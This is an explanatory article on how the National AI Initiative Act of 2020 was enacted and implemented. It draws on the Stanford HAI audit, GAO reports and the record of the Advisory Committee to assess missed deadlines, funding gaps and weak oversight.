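# Eddie Bernice Johnson's National AI Initiative Act: Assessments of Its Implementation and Legacy

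## What the Act required and how it became law

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is a United States law that organizes federal support for artificial intelligence. It directs the President to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, provides for an office and committees to coordinate federal agencies' work, and authorizes spending on research, education and technical standards. Congress passed it as Division E of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2021.

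Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) in 2020. On March 12 of that year, she and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216, the bill from which the Act grew.

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), opens with findings that the government lacked a clear understanding of what AI could do, that researchers had too little access to data and computing power, and that there were too few standards for judging AI systems. In the House Science Committee announcement, Johnson called for more investment in research and training "governed by principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness, and transparency". Lucas argued that without a national strategy, the country would lose its narrow lead over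 its competitors.

### The route through the defense bill

H.R. 6216 never left committee. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), lists 17 sponsors, eleven Democrats and six Republicans, and shows only one step after introduction, referral to the committee that Johnson chaired. The bill's text instead became law as part of the annual defense authorization bill.

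Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat and one of the 17 sponsors, was well placed to advance the bill. She noted in an opinion article for *The Hill* that she sat on both the Science and the Armed Services committees. When Armed Services considered the defense bill, Horn offered an amendment drawn from H.R. 6216. It covered an interagency coordination office, research at three agencies and a report on the workforce, according to Lewis-Burke's *HASC Approves FY 2021 National Defense Authorization Bill*. Horn also proposed a separate floor amendment to authorize funding for the programs, beginning with $64 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency (Congressional Record, July 20, 2020). Another floor amendment, from Conor Lamb and Mike Garcia, added an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration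 (NOAA), according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020).

The House passed the defense bill on July 21 by 295 votes to 125, and the Senate passed its own version in November. LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) shows that the Speaker named Johnson, Garcia and Mikie Sherrill to negotiate the science provisions with the Senate. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021), a law-firm blog post, lists the Senate bill S. 1558 beside H.R. 6216 among the bills that the final text built on. On December 8, when the House approved the negotiated text, Johnson and Lucas said in a House Science Committee press statement that enactment would be one of the year's "signature achievements".

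President Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23, 2020, over matters unrelated to AI. The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto on December 28, and the Act became law when the Senate did the same, 81 to 13, on January 1, 2021.

A January 2025 draft by the advisory committee that the Act created, NAIAC (2025), wrongly states that Trump signed the Act on December 20, 2019, almost three months before Johnson introduced her bill. FedScoop (2025) repeated the claim that he signed it in its report on the draft, but gave the year as 2020. The House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) gives the correct month, January 2021.

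### The coordinating bodies

The Act, most of which is now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter, divides responsibility for running the Initiative among three bodies.

The first is the National AI Initiative Office (the Initiative Office). The Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) must establish it and appoint its head. Its staff support the two committees described below and act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities and states. They also conduct public outreach and promote use of the Initiative's results across government. The Act sets no deadline for opening the office.

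The OSTP Director must also establish or designate an Interagency Committee and co-chair it with a representative of the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation (NSF), in yearly rotation. The committee must write a strategic plan for AI with goals, priorities and metrics, and propose a coordinated budget for the Initiative every year as part of the President's budget request. It must also send fifteen congressional committees a yearly report that summarizes spending at six departments and agencies and describes any research institutes they have established.

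The National AI Advisory Committee (the Advisory Committee) gives the President and the Initiative Office outside advice on thirteen subjects listed in the Act, from competition with other countries to legal accountability for AI systems. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. Its chair must also form a subcommittee to advise on bias, data security and legal standards in law enforcement's use of AI, including facial recognition.

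The most important of the thirteen subjects for judging the executive branch's performance is progress in implementing the Initiative, which the Advisory Committee must review using the metrics in the strategic plan. However, the committee's first report was due a year before the plan that was to contain those metrics. The review also matters more than it would have under Johnson's bill, H.R. 6216, which would have required the Interagency Committee's yearly report to assess how agencies were carrying out the strategic plan. The final Act kept the spending figures but dropped the assessment, leaving only the Advisory Committee to review progress regularly.

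### Studies, research programs and standards

Two of the Act's tasks were one-off studies. For one, NSF had to contract with the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, for a report on AI's effects on the American workforce. This provision never entered the U.S. Code, but AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes it as section 5105 in its copy of the law (*National AI Initiative Act*, 2021).

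The other was a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system of computing power, data sets and support for researchers and students. The NSF Director, in coordination with OSTP, had to set up a task force with four members from the Interagency Committee, four from higher education and four from private organizations. The task force was to study whether the resource was feasible and advisable and to write a roadmap covering its ownership, governance, security, privacy and funding, but the Act did not order anyone to build it. The task force had to give Congress an interim report within twelve months of the last appointment and a final report within six months of the interim one, and would dissolve 90 days after the final report.

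The research programs are more open-ended. NSF must fund a network of National AI Research Institutes, each working on a sector such as health or agriculture or on a general problem such as trustworthiness. Initial awards last five years, and other agencies may also fund institutes. NSF must also fund AI research and education more broadly, including grants to help universities recruit faculty. It must test a faster way of awarding grants, starting with AI. The Energy Department must run its own AI research program and make high-performance computing available at the national laboratories, and NOAA must establish its AI center.

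Congress weakened one provision of Johnson's bill. H.R. 6216 would have required applicants for NSF and Energy Department AI funding to include a statement on the ethics and risks of their research, starting within 18 months. The Act only directs the two agencies to report to Congress on options for such a requirement.

The Act's best-known provision is in its NIST section, which the U.S. Code places apart from the rest. Under this provision, the agency's director "shall work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems (the NIST framework). The framework must provide standards and methods for developing such systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks, along with common definitions of properties such as explainability, safety, privacy and bias. It may not require the use of particular technology products. NIST also had to write guidance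 on voluntary data sharing and on documenting the data sets used to train AI.

Most of the dated duties run from January 1, 2021:

| Due | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2021 | NSF | Contract for the workforce study |
| May 1, 2021 | OSTP and NSF directors | Appointment of the NAIRR task force |
| January 1, 2022 | Advisory Committee | First report, then one at least every three years |
| January 1, 2022 | NIST | Guidance on data sharing and data set documentation |
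| January 1, 2023 | Interagency Committee | Strategic plan, with updates at least every three years |
| January 1, 2023 | NIST | Voluntary risk management framework, with periodic updates |
| January 1, 2023 | National Academies | Workforce report |
| Yearly from fiscal 2022, within 90 days of the budget request | Interagency Committee | Spending report to Congress |

The Initiative itself expires ten years after enactment, on January 1, 2031. Johnson's bill had no expiry date.

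### The money

For fiscal years 2021 to 2025 the Act authorizes $4.796 billion for NSF, $1.150 billion for the Energy Department and $390.7 million for NIST. NOAA's center adds $10 million, for 2021 only. The total is about $6.35 billion. The sums in H.R. 6216 as Johnson introduced it come to about $6.34 billion, and the NOAA money accounts for the difference between bill and Act. (The same chapter of the Code includes a veterans' health program with sums of its own, but that program comes from another law.)

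The Act authorized these sums but did not provide them. An authorization permits spending up to a given amount, but an agency receives nothing until Congress passes a separate appropriation, which may be smaller or may never come. According to LegiScan's summary of the defense bill, budget authority comes only in later appropriations laws. Congress had already enacted its main appropriations package for fiscal year 2021 on December 27, 2020, before the Act became law. The section on research institutes opens by making the program subject to the availability of funds.

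The Act also authorizes no specific sum for the Initiative Office, the two committees or the NAIRR task force. The Initiative Office must have "sufficient staff", some on loan from other agencies, and OSTP must send Congress a yearly estimate of what the office needs and what each agency will contribute. The coordinating bodies therefore depended on contributions from the agencies they were supposed to coordinate.

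### What the Act leaves alone

The Act directs the President, department heads and agency directors, and places no duties on companies that develop AI. It names companies as research partners, possible committee members and parties to consult, and the NIST framework is voluntary for them. Outsiders face conditions only if they take federal money. A funded institute, for example, must be in the United States. AGORA classes the Act as a law that applies primarily to government. Even for government the Act is mild, with no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline.

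It also includes little about how agencies should use AI in their own operations. A separate law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, covers that subject. Congress enacted it within the December 27 appropriations package, and it gave duties to the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, among others. The two laws are easy to confuse because they have similar names and were enacted five days apart. The Data Foundation's page *AI in Government Act* begins with the defense law and Division E. The distinction matters when judging an agency's performance, because failure to meet a duty under one law is not evidence of failure under the other.

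### What was new and what Congress wrote into law

Much of what the Act requires was already under way before it became law. The White House argued this when it announced the Initiative Office in January 2021, presenting the Act as bipartisan support for the Trump administration's existing policy. The outgoing administration had an interest in claiming credit, but several of its examples support its argument. The Select Committee on AI, a group of senior research officials that the White House chartered in 2018, became the Act's Interagency Committee, with a larger membership and permanent status. NSF opened the research institutes program in 2019, and the White House says the institutes were announced in 2020. The administration had also begun regular updates to a strategic plan for AI research in 2019, and a yearly tally of federal AI research spending under an executive order.

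The Act gave these programs a firmer legal basis. A president alone can revoke an executive order or disband a White House committee, but removing a statutory duty requires another act of Congress.

The Initiative Office, the Advisory Committee with its law enforcement subcommittee, and the workforce study were new. The risk framework was also new, according to the White House, and extended standards work that the administration had ordered in 2019.

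The NAIRR task force was also new, and it came from a separate bill, H.R. 7096, which Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Sherrill introduced on June 4, 2020 (Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 7096*, 2020). Johnson's bill had instead proposed that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, study computing needs. H.R. 7096 also died in the House Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020), and it also survived through the defense bill. ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud* reported that the Armed Services Committee's version included it. The American Institute of Physics's summary of H.R. 7096, *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, defines the research resource in almost the same words as the Act.

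## The Stanford audit of December 2022 and the laws it covered

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, the best-known assessment of federal AI policy from these years, did not examine Johnson's Act. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho wrote the white paper for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which released it on December 20, 2022. Their conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, followed in August 2023 with the full data.

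The audit covers three other laws. The AI in Government Act is a 2020 statute on agencies' own use of AI, and the other two are executive orders by President Trump. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 (the 2019 order) directed agencies to promote AI research, open up data and computing power, train workers and plan how to regulate AI. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 (the 2020 order) set principles for the government's own AI systems and required agencies to disclose those systems.

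Lawrence and colleagues left Johnson's Act out of the audit because the Advisory Committee has a statutory duty to track the Initiative's progress, according to a footnote in the conference version. Ho sat on that committee at the time. The reasoning is fair, but the Act does not require the committee to check each provision, as the audit did for the other three laws.

### How the audit counted

Lawrence and colleagues listed every instruction to a federal body in the three texts, typically a clause saying that an agency "shall publish" or "shall consider" something. They found 46 and set one aside because its deadline had not yet arrived. They sorted the instructions into those with a fixed deadline, those that called for a product without giving a date, and those that described a continuing duty with neither a date nor a definite product.

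The Stanford researchers searched for public evidence on each of the 45 instructions up to November 23, 2022. They coded an instruction green if an agency had carried it out, even late, and red if the deadline had passed with no public sign of action or if the evidence pointed strongly to failure. They marked the rest as not known. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. However, the rules for red and not known overlap. A task whose deadline had passed with no public sign of action counts as a failure under one rule, but as not known under another if the lack of evidence could simply mean that nobody had to report on it.

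The headline result is that the researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements as implemented. The appendix tables of the conference version add up as follows:

| Law | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| 2020 order | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

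The verified share is therefore 27 percent, well under the headline figure. Only the 2019 order, at 39 percent, comes close to 40. The correct total is 12 of 45. The main text of the conference version gives it as "11 of 45" and 27 percent, but 11 of 45 is 24 percent, and the three categories would then add up to 44.

The largest group is the 26 requirements whose status the researchers could not establish. Because the headline finding reflects only what an outsider could confirm, the true rate could be anywhere from 27 percent, if agencies had carried out none of these requirements, to 84 percent, if they had carried out all of them.

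Across all three laws, agencies implemented requirements with deadlines at almost the same rate as those without (7 of 26 against 5 of 19), according to tables by Lawrence and colleagues. Within the executive orders, however, Lawrence and colleagues note that agencies more often carried out tasks that had a date and a deliverable.

### The missed deadlines in the AI in Government Act

The strongest evidence of failure is that agencies met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had to send Congress a plan for an AI job classification by May 2021. By July 2022 it had to create the classification and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had to issue a memorandum by October 2021 on buying AI, limiting discrimination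 and promoting innovation. Agencies then had until April 2022 to post their plans for following the memorandum.

These four failures stem largely from one lapse at OMB and one at OPM, since agencies could hardly plan to follow a memorandum that did not exist. Lawrence and colleagues could verify only one requirement, the creation of an AI center of excellence at the General Services Administration.

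Some of the executive order requirements that count as implemented were also met late. OMB's guidance on regulating AI and a report to the president on cloud computing each arrived more than a year after the deadline in the 2019 order.

### Agency plans for regulating AI

The late OMB guidance delayed another task in the 2019 order, which required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for dealing with AI. OMB asked them to describe their legal authority over AI, the information they collected from companies, any legal limits on collecting or sharing it, regulatory barriers that outsiders had raised, and any rules they were considering. The plans were due in May 2021, but by November 2022, 36 of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had not published one. These included the Transportation Department, whose branches regulate aircraft and car safety.

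The five published plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. Both departments count equally toward the five because each had posted a plan.

Some agencies have little power over private uses of AI, so an empty plan is not always a sign of neglect. The U.S. Agency for International Development also reported nothing under any of the five headings. Lawrence and colleagues credit that agency with a commitment to transparency, but cite the Energy Department's plan as a reason to doubt that agencies had really looked. They may be right about Energy, but an empty plan is not enough to show it.

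The figure of 41 agencies is an estimate. The order applied to "implementing agencies", to be chosen by the leaders of the Select Committee on AI, the White House group that later became the Act's Interagency Committee. Lawrence and colleagues found no public list of these agencies, and a committee member they asked did not answer, so they drew up their own list from cabinet-level bodies and independent regulators. Some of the 36 may never have had to write a plan.

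### Inventories of AI uses

The 2020 order required most civilian agencies to compile and publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Agencies had to share the first inventories within government by March 22, 2022, and publish them within 120 days of completing them. Lawrence and colleagues searched for inventories from 220 agencies and found none for 168, or 76 percent.

Many of the 220 are small and may not use AI at all, and the order did not make clear whether an agency with nothing to list still had to publish a statement. The researchers therefore repeated the count for agencies with more than 400 employees, and again for those that an earlier study had found using or considering AI in 2019. They also grouped agencies under their parent departments:

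| Agencies | No inventory, each agency counted separately | No inventory, grouped by parent |
|---|---|---|
| All covered | 168 of 220 | 61 of 78 |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 | 21 of 37 |
| Known AI use | 23 of 49 | 11 of 23 |

The last row is the fairest test, and nearly half of the agencies still failed it. (The conference version contains another slip here. Its text puts the number of parent agencies in this row that had published at 11, but its list of names shows 12 that had and 11 that had not.)

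The biggest departments did much better. Of 22 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law on agencies' financial management, 17 had published an inventory or a statement that they had no relevant uses. The total for all 78 parent agencies was also 17, which suggests that those that had published neither were mostly smaller bodies, along with a handful of large ones. Several of these large agencies, including the Education and Treasury departments, published an inventory or an explanation after the white paper came out.

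Published inventories could be incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check travelers, although the border agency had a public website about it and had published six privacy assessments. The Energy Department reported 45 uses from three of its offices, while a different office had boasted in 2020 of more than 60 AI projects.

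### The diagnosis and its limits

Lawrence and colleagues conclude that their findings "strongly suggest" a resource shortage, a leadership vacuum and a capacity gap, which vague instructions made worse. Their data best support the point about vagueness. The orders did not make clear which bodies counted as agencies or what counted as AI, and agencies interpreted both terms very differently. NOAA, for instance, listed 36 uses, many of them scientific research.

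The evidence on capacity is thinner, because the audit counted public documents and did not compare the budgets, staff or vacancies of agencies that complied with those of agencies that did not. Lawrence and colleagues base their claim that agencies lack expertise on earlier research, such as an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020. They are also more cautious in places than in their conclusion, asking Congress for more money "if bureaucratic capacity is to blame".

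They also allow for other explanations. Agencies may put less effort into a policy they expect the next president to drop, and Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election. Agencies may also neglect tasks far from their main work, or take up those that help them win funding. NOAA's long list could be an example, since it showed the public what more money for AI might buy.

The count also gives every requirement the same weight, so an instruction to consider AI when drawing up research budgets counts as much as a new job classification for the whole civil service. Lawrence and colleagues reply that several of the most important items were not done, which is true of the OMB memorandum and the job classification. They are less able to answer the objection that agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields, because they found few comparable studies. Without a baseline, the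 audit cannot show that AI posed a special problem.

### GAO's later checks

Unlike the Stanford researchers, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could question officials and obtain agencies' internal submissions. Its December 2023 report, *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, examined 23 large civilian agencies and the central offices that guide them. It found that ten of the 23 had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some and one was exempt. OMB still had no guidance on acquiring and using AI, and OPM still had no job category for AI work. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and 15 of those agencies needed to correct their inventories.

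GAO's figures also show how relying on public evidence could have affected the Stanford audit's results. In the inventories that agencies submitted to OMB for fiscal year 2022, GAO counted 25 AI uses at the Treasury, 18 at the General Services Administration and one at the Education Department. The Stanford search had found no public inventory from any of the three. The agencies may have filed after that search, or they may have already compiled inventories without publishing them. Not publishing them would still have broken the 2020 order, which required publication, but it would not mean the agencies were unable to compile them.

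The quality of the submissions further supports the idea of a capacity gap. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 AI uses, but only five gave full information on every use. Two agencies listed systems they later decided were not AI.

GAO also confirmed the confusion over regulatory plans, finding that OSTP had not told agencies whether the 2019 order covered them. Some agencies told GAO that they had not known it did and so were unsure what they had to do. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reports that OSTP rejected GAO's recommendation to notify agencies, arguing that the order required it to help choose them but not to notify them. For the agencies that had not known, the missing plan was at least partly the White House's fault, and more staff would not have fixed the problem.

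A second GAO review, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (September 2024), had a far better result. It checked 13 requirements of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and found all of them fully implemented.

GAO's choice of the 13 requirements partly explains this result, which is little evidence about the rest of the order. Of the order's more than 100 requirements, GAO reviewed only those that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. They fell to a few central offices, so the review did not test whether scores of separate agencies could comply. Some were also easy to meet. Two required an office only to consider an option, and others required the White House to set up a council and a task force.

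Even so, the contrast with the earlier record is hard to explain by selection alone. OMB and OPM, which missed the deadlines in the AI in Government Act, met every requirement that GAO tested. One requirement was guidance on agencies' use of AI, which OMB issued in March 2024, nearly two and a half years after the earlier law's deadline for a memorandum on much the same subject. A lack of staff or expertise does not easily explain why the same offices failed the first time and succeeded the second. Attention from the president probably mattered more, which would support the leadership part of the Stanford diagnosis.

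### What the audit can say about Johnson's Act

The audit is relevant to Johnson's Act only because the laws involve some of the same offices. Lawrence and colleagues list the Initiative Office and OMB among the White House bodies that must provide leadership, and they ask Congress to give agencies the resources to hire technical experts. OSTP, which houses the Initiative Office, also left agencies unsure of their duties under the 2019 order. This is indirect evidence of weak coordination at the White House.

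Some of the indirect evidence is favorable. Among the 12 requirements they could verify, the researchers credit agencies with giving AI priority in research budgets, partly because of a yearly budget supplement issued in the names of the Initiative Office and an older federal computing research program. They also cite the Initiative Office's online guide to computing resources as evidence that agencies acted on another instruction in the 2019 order.

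## How the Act's own offices, reports and programs were carried out

The executive branch set up the bodies the Act called for and produced its main reports, usually after the deadline. The research and standards programs have lasted well, but oversight has not. The Advisory Committee, the Initiative's only regular reviewer, first met four months after its first report was due. There is little sign that it ever carried out the review the Act describes.

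| Duty | Deadline | Delivery | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative Office | None | January 2021 | On GAO's list of active bodies in September 2025 |
| Advisory Committee | None | April 2022 | No meetings scheduled and no member list online in July 2026 |
| Advisory Committee reports | January 1, 2022, then at least every three years | May 2023; another approved January 2025 | Next due by January 2028, if the 2025 report counts |
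| Strategic plan | January 1, 2023, then updates at least every three years | May 2023 | Update fell due in 2026; OSTP sought public comments in April 2025 |
| Spending reports to Congress | Yearly, within 90 days of the budget request | Agency figures in yearly budget supplements | Still required |
| NIST framework | January 1, 2023 | January 2023 | In use; the White House called for a revision in July 2025 |
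| National Academies workforce study | January 1, 2023 | November 2024 | Complete |
| NAIRR plan | Six months after the interim report | January 2023 | Pilot since January 2024; operations center announced September 2026 |
| Research institutes | None | First awards in 2020, 11 more in 2021 | Still an NSF duty |

### The late reports

The Advisory Committee's first report was late because the committee's members were not appointed until after it was due. NIST (2021) published the call for nominations in September 2021, less than four months before the deadline. The committee was formed in April 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI duties, and its 26 members first met that May.

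The committee took another year to produce its report, NAIAC (2023). The report did not cover AI in criminal justice, because the law enforcement subcommittee that the Act required had only just gained its members. That subcommittee published its first report in February 2024.

The workforce study was the most overdue. The National Academies published it, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, almost two years after the deadline. The delay allowed it to take account of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only a month before that deadline.

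The Interagency Committee had an easier task with the strategic plan, since it could revise the national AI research plan that the Obama administration had published in 2016. The new version was about five months late, but the delay might not have mattered much. Omaar (2022) points out in *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* that the plan sets research priorities but does not direct policy or funding, which the President and Congress decide through the budget.

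The yearly spending reports are harder to judge. The annual budget supplement gives figures for each agency's AI research and covers much of what the Act requires, but its publication does not prove that Congress received the full report on time.

### The NIST framework

NIST released its risk management framework less than a month late. According to NAIAC, by May 2023 California was already using the framework, and members of Congress, civil rights organizations and companies had welcomed it. NIST supplies NAIAC's staff, so the committee was not a neutral judge, but it also used the framework's definition of an AI system in its own work.

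The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The Act requires periodic updates to the framework but leaves their content largely to NIST, so it does little to prevent such changes.

NIST still treats the Act as a source of authority. When it relaunched its AI Consortium in 2026, NIST cited its directives under the Act alongside a 2025 executive order and the Action Plan. The consortium began in 2023 with more than 280 organizations working on AI measurement and safety.

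### Research institutes and shared computing

NSF set up 11 AI research institutes in 2021, with more than $220 million in funding and ties to 40 states, according to Omaar. Another round in May 2023 brought the total to 25.

The Act required only a roadmap for the NAIRR, which the task force completed in January 2023. NAIAC urged the government that May to carry it out, and NSF opened a pilot in January 2024. A year later, NAIAC was still asking for the pilot's funding to be extended.

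In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run for the AI research resource, according to Jamison (2026) in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. The center is meant to help NSF widen access to computing power, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

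This suggests that NSF now plans for a lasting service, but the service also needs to be large enough. In 2022 Omaar cited an earlier estimate that academic demand for NSF and Energy Department high-performance computers was more than three times the supply. The NAIRR's value depends on how far it narrows that gap, and a new center alone does not show that it will.

### Authorized and actual spending

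Omaar also gives each agency's spending on AI research for fiscal year 2021 and the Biden administration's request for 2022. The table compares those figures with the sums in the Act, in millions of dollars:

| Agency | Authorized, 2021 | Enacted, 2021 | Authorized, 2022 | Requested, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 868.0 | 639.0 | 911.4 | 744.7 |
| Energy Department | 200.0 | 278.8 | 214.0 | 231.7 |
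| NIST | 64.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 | 46.9 |
| NOAA | 10.0 | 2.2 | none | 2.2 |

The 2021 figures are a baseline rather than a response to the Act, because that year's main appropriations package came before it. For 2022, the administration requested 82 percent of the authorized sum for NSF and 67 percent for NIST. These requests exceeded the previous year's spending by 17 percent for NSF and 47 percent for NIST, but the shortfall from the authorized sums began with the White House's request, before Congress had made any cuts.

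The Energy Department is the exception, with spending above the authorized amount in both years. The comparison is rough because the spending figures cover all of an agency's AI research, including projects that began long before 2021, while the authorizations cover the activities in the Act, some of them educational. The Energy Department's higher figure therefore does not show that Congress overfunded the Act. The comparison also covers only the first two of the five years for which the Act authorized money.

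The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018, called for far more spending. It wanted civilian AI research funding to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Omaar calculated that the government needed at least $2 billion in 2022 and $4 billion in 2023 to follow that path. The actual request for 2022 was about $1.7 billion across all civilian agencies.

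### The 2022 report card

Omaar wrote the report card for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors more federal support for AI. It grades nine areas of policy on a four-step scale from "failing" to "surpassing" expectations, according to whether policy keeps the United States level with its competitors. Five of the areas overlap with the Act:

| Policy area | Grade | Related part of the Act |
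|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Approaching | Research funding, Initiative Office |
| Regional technology hubs | Meeting | Research institutes |
| Workforce | Failing | Education and training |
| Access to data and computing | Approaching | NAIRR task force |
| Technical standards | Meeting | NIST's duties |

None of these grades is for the Act itself. The failing workforce grade is due in large part to immigration rules and patchy computer science teaching in schools, which the Act could do little about. The research grade depends partly on tax credits for companies. The hubs grade comes closest to assessing one of the Act's programs, because it is based mainly on the institutes, but it reflects where NSF placed them, not what they discovered.

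Omaar declined to judge how effectively the Initiative Office coordinated research because the office was still new. The report card lists the strategic plan as that office's responsibility, but the Act assigns it to the Interagency Committee. The mistake is understandable because the same part of the White House supports both bodies.

### The missing review

The Advisory Committee was supposed to judge the Initiative against the metrics in the strategic plan. But the plan came out in the same month as the committee's first report, too late for the committee to use any metrics it contained.

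The committee had more time afterward, and by May 2024 it had interviewed more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions, by its own count in NAIAC (2024). NIST's archive list, *NAIAC* (2025), has 33 publications from May 2023 to October 2024, on subjects such as AI literacy, government purchasing and police use of AI. None of the titles mentions a review of the Initiative against its metrics. One of the more general reports could contain such a review under another heading, but neither the list of objectives in the first report nor the ten focus areas in the January 2025 draft includes one.

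The duty had not lapsed, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), filed that September, repeats it almost word for word. The committee seems to have seen its role mainly as advising on AI policy in general, which the Act also asked it to do. Its unpaid members had thirteen subjects to cover and had to choose among them, and the chatbot boom was more pressing than an audit of federal coordination.

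### What the Advisory Committee said

NAIAC made 24 recommendations in 2023, including that the White House fill its vacant AI leadership posts, among them director of the Initiative Office, and that the office receive enough money to carry out its mission. The committee also asked agencies to keep implementing existing laws and executive orders on AI, which implies that they had not finished.

In its draft of January 2025, NAIAC raised the problem again, asking the incoming Trump administration to "fully staff and resource" the Initiative Office, with a director who would report to a White House chief technology officer. Two such requests, made 20 months apart to presidents of different parties, are good evidence that the office was weaker than Congress intended, though they don't show how many people worked there in between.

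The Advisory Committee's draft also recommended a strategy to evaluate AI research spending across agencies, and a coordinating body to set funding priorities. The Act had already given much of this work to the Interagency Committee. That the Advisory Committee still asked for it four years later suggests the work was not being done well. Its members may also have overlooked the existing duty, since the draft gets the date of the Act wrong.

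### The committee's independence

The Commerce Department has considerable power over the advisory committee. Under the NIST charter, the Commerce Secretary appoints the members, who serve at the Secretary's discretion, and chooses the chair and vice chair. A NIST official approves every agenda, attends every meeting and may adjourn meetings. The committee's reports go to the President and Congress through the Secretary. Yet Commerce is one of the departments whose work the committee reviews, because it includes NIST and helps lead the Interagency Committee.

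The committee also seems to have deferred somewhat to the White House. It issued a statement strongly supporting President Biden's 2023 executive order, and in the introduction to its 2025 draft it said that its recommendations align with the new Trump administration's stated priorities. This is not surprising, since an advisory body needs whoever is in office to listen to it, but it is an awkward position for a reviewer.

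The committee did criticize the executive branch. In February 2024 it recommended narrowing two exceptions, one of them for sensitive law enforcement systems, that let agencies leave AI uses out of their public inventories. It also complained bluntly about vacant posts. But many of its other requests, including some for NIST, were for more money or staff, which the offices concerned had no reason to oppose.

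Members' outside jobs raise a different concern, that industry ties could affect the committee's advice on regulation. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists members from Google, Anthropic and Salesforce, as well as the AFL-CIO labor federation and the research group Data & Society. Industry ties are less relevant to whether agencies met their deadlines.

### The committee since January 2025

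The committee approved the draft report on January 28, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The original members' three-year appointments would have expired that spring unless the Commerce Secretary renewed them. NIST (2025) included the committee in its yearly call for nominations in April. After the AI Action Plan came out in July, NIST called for candidates again and added the plan's subjects to those on which members might advise.

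The result of these appeals is unclear. As of July 22, 2026, the committee's page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no members or scheduled meetings. It still included a call for nominations, along with instructions to email NIST for a list of members, so the committee may have members whom NIST has not publicized. Even so, its charter calls for at least two meetings a year, and a committee created to give public advice is of limited use if the public cannot easily find out who its members are.

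Meanwhile, President Trump has turned to bodies that do not depend on the Act. In March 2026 he appointed the first members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The President can therefore take advice and coordinate policy without the Act's bodies, whether or not they are fully staffed.

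### GAO's list of duties

GAO's September 2025 report is the broadest official account of what the Act still requires. It lists 94 duties that apply across the government or affect all of it, as of July 2025. They come from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. At least 19 come from the Act. The White House and the Interagency Committee are responsible for nine of these, the Commerce Department and the Advisory Committee for another nine, and NSF for one, which concerns the research institutes.

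GAO set out to describe these duties, and its report does not cover whether anyone has carried them out. An entry on the list means only that an obligation remains in force. GAO likewise describes the Initiative Office as run by a director and staff on loan from agencies, which is the arrangement in the Act, but gives neither a director's name nor a number of staff. The list also omits finished tasks, such as the workforce study and the NAIRR roadmap, so it is not a record of what the Act achieved.

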